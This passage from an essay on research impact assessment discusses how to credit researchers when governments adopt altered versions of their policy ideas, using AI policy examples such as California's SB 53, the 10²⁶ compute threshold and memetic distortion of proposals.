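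But assigning signed credit requires more information than an assessor usually has. Derrick and colleagues could hardly say when a simplifying assumption about markets had become a dogma before the financial crisis, because they found the influence of economists so diffuse. In AI policy, the effects are often unknown. The rule could also discourage researchers from advising governments, since they would be answerable for whatever officials did with the advice.

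In the third case, the invented town of Carford, all the rules give full credit, provided the assessor finds the policy, which goes by another name. The assessor could also give too much credit. Carford's councillors may have thought of the yearly recalculation themselves, in which case the campaign deserves no credit for it, however close the match.

The fourth case depends on the date of the assessment. If Burford hands its "living wage" to the independent body five years after adopting the name, an assessor who closed the file in the first year will have recorded a failure. Ideas can become more useful with time. Béland and Cox (2024), in *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, argue that "solidarity" and "sustainability" began as wide-ranging concepts and grew into durable ways of justifying policy proposals. But their argument is about persuasion, and a label can become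 very persuasive without gaining any requirements. Evidence from company safety frameworks is mixed on whether substance tends to follow an empty promise. For credit, the practical answer is to date every score and repeat the assessment later.

Another weakness of threshold credit is that small disagreements can have large effects. With equal weights, California's SB 53 scored 0.43 against the 2023 white paper on a strict reading and 0.64 on a generous one. With a threshold of 0.5, the white paper would get no credit on the strict reading and most of the credit on the generous one. A threshold is still useful as a warning against giving credit when a policy only uses the name.

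Proportional credit avoids this jump but treats half an idea as worth half the whole. That may be true of a list of separate reforms, but not when the parts depend on each other, as with privatisation in countries that lacked secure property rights. Of the three rules, only signed credit measures whether the adopted policy did any good, though it makes more sense as a judgement on the policy than on the researcher.

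### Who is responsible for a distortion

Blaming researchers for an altered idea is fair only if they could have foreseen the change and done something about it. Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies existential risk, defines "memetic downside risks" as risks of unintended harm from the way ideas evolve. People repeat an idea imperfectly, which creates variants, and some variants spread better than others. An idea can therefore change in a predictable direction even if nobody means to distort it.

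Convergence Analysis expects ideas to evolve in four directions:

- Simplicity: short versions are easier to remember and repeat, as happened with "earning to give".
- Salience: striking versions attract more attention. If a researcher explains why advanced AI needs careful thought, the most widely shared article may be the one that predicts extinction within twenty years and omits the researcher's proposed solutions.
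- Usefulness: people pass on versions that help them. This is usually good, but not if it helps them do something harmful.
- Perceived usefulness: versions that promise more spread further. "This treatment cures cancer" beats a summary that mentions the small sample.

Random errors add to these. In policy, cost is probably another pressure, because a ministry can adopt a phrase for free but has to pay for inspectors.

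Convergence Analysis admits that much of its analysis is speculative and that many insights of memetics may be common sense under a technical name. It gives examples but doesn't measure how often ideas move in each direction. The analysis is still useful for judging foreseeability, because it suggests that qualifications, expensive duties and anything that takes a paragraph to explain are likely to be dropped from a proposal first.

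Researchers therefore share responsibility if they leave a central term vague. If they ask for "appropriate safeguards", they can expect some companies to choose weak ones. When the science doesn't allow more precision, researchers can say so and propose who should supply the details and by when. They bear more responsibility if they choose a vague label to win allies, because they are counting on people to interpret it in different ways.

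The 10²⁶ threshold shows that complexity raises a similar problem. Anderljung and colleagues had paired the figure with a warning and suggested lowering it over time by a formula, but the states adopted only the figure. The warning appeared beside the figure in the white paper's appendix, but a legislator who took the figure from President Biden's order might never have seen the warning. The researchers could have made the loss less likely by including the formula wherever they mentioned the figure. But they had stated the problem clearly, and the legislators are mostly responsible for leaving the figure fixed.

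Adopters who knowingly weaken a clear proposal are almost entirely responsible for the change. If a legislator changes "shall" to "may" in a model bill, the bill's drafter could hardly have prevented it. The change may still be justified, for instance if the legislature has no power to impose the duty, in which case it is a legal correction and nobody deserves blame.

Even an explicit warning can't always prevent misuse. In a 2013 paper, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted private traits from people's Facebook "likes" and warned that misuse of such predictions could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life. The following year a researcher built an app that collected data from Facebook users and their friends. Its users had agreed to academic use only, but the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on an estimated 50 million people or more. The people who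 broke the terms of consent are more to blame than Kosinski and his colleagues, who had warned of the danger.

How researchers respond to altered adoption also matters. The net zero scientists publicly objected to the looser use of their term, and METR corrected its 2023 proposal within a month when readers mistook it for a substitute for regulation. Early correction is worth the trouble, even though a researcher whose funder counts mentions gains whenever someone uses the label without its substance, and so has a reason to stay silent. Convergence Analysis notes that false information often continues to influence people's reasoning even when they remember the retraction. The movement against vaccination kept growing after *The Lancet* retracted the vaccine paper in 2010.

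### Distortion as the price of reach

A good reply to this caution is that an idea may go undistorted because hardly anybody has heard it. Convergence Analysis itself says that a downside risk lowers the expected value of spreading an idea but does not necessarily make it negative.

Suppose a research group can run a broad campaign or brief one government in detail. The campaign leads three governments to adopt the idea faithfully and seven to adopt a distorted version. The briefing leads to one faithful adoption. If the distorted versions have no effect, the campaign does three times as much good as the briefing. If each does harm equal to a fraction *h* of the good that a faithful adoption does, the campaign is worth 3 − 7*h* faithful adoptions and the briefing is worth 1. The campaign is better as long as *h* is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

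A group that favours reach is therefore betting that distorted versions are mostly harmless. The bet is reasonable for the living wage, because Burford's employees are no worse paid than before. It is riskier for safety cases and outside evaluations, because people rely on them when deciding whether to use a dangerous system, and a careless one can easily do more harm than none. The choice is also less stark than in the example, since a group can campaign for a simple message and publish a precise list of essential components with it.

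### Fidelity, effect and contribution

Each credit rule combines several questions into one number. An assessor should instead report three findings, each with its date and evidence.

The first is fidelity, measured against a stated baseline and purpose, including any essential components that are missing. The second is the effect of the adopted version compared with what would have happened without it, including any false assurance it creates. This effect is often unknown, and writing "unknown" is then more informative than entering a zero, which readers may take to mean that somebody looked and found no effect.

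The third is the researcher's contribution, or how much the research changed what policymakers did. Experiments show this most clearly. Hjort and colleagues could attribute the 10 percentage points to the information because they randomly chose which mayors received it. For a single law, an assessor has to rely on dated drafts, distinctive wording and interviews with the drafters, and should ask who else was proposing the same thing.

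Fidelity, contribution and effect can differ within a single case. Carford has high fidelity, but the campaign may have contributed nothing. The vaccine paper had high fidelity and probably a large contribution, but its effect was terrible. If an assessor multiplied the three, a harmless proposal that everyone ignored could get the same score as an excellent one that officials had already thought of.

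For SB 53 and the 2023 white paper, an assessor in December 2026 could report a fidelity of 0.43 to 0.64 with equal weights, and add that the law doesn't require outside scrutiny. The law's effect would be unknown, because it would have been in force for less than a year. The white paper plausibly contributed to the computing-power threshold, since the figures match, but legislators could have taken the figure from another source. To find out whether the paper contributed to the rest of the law, the assessor would have to ask the people who drafted it.
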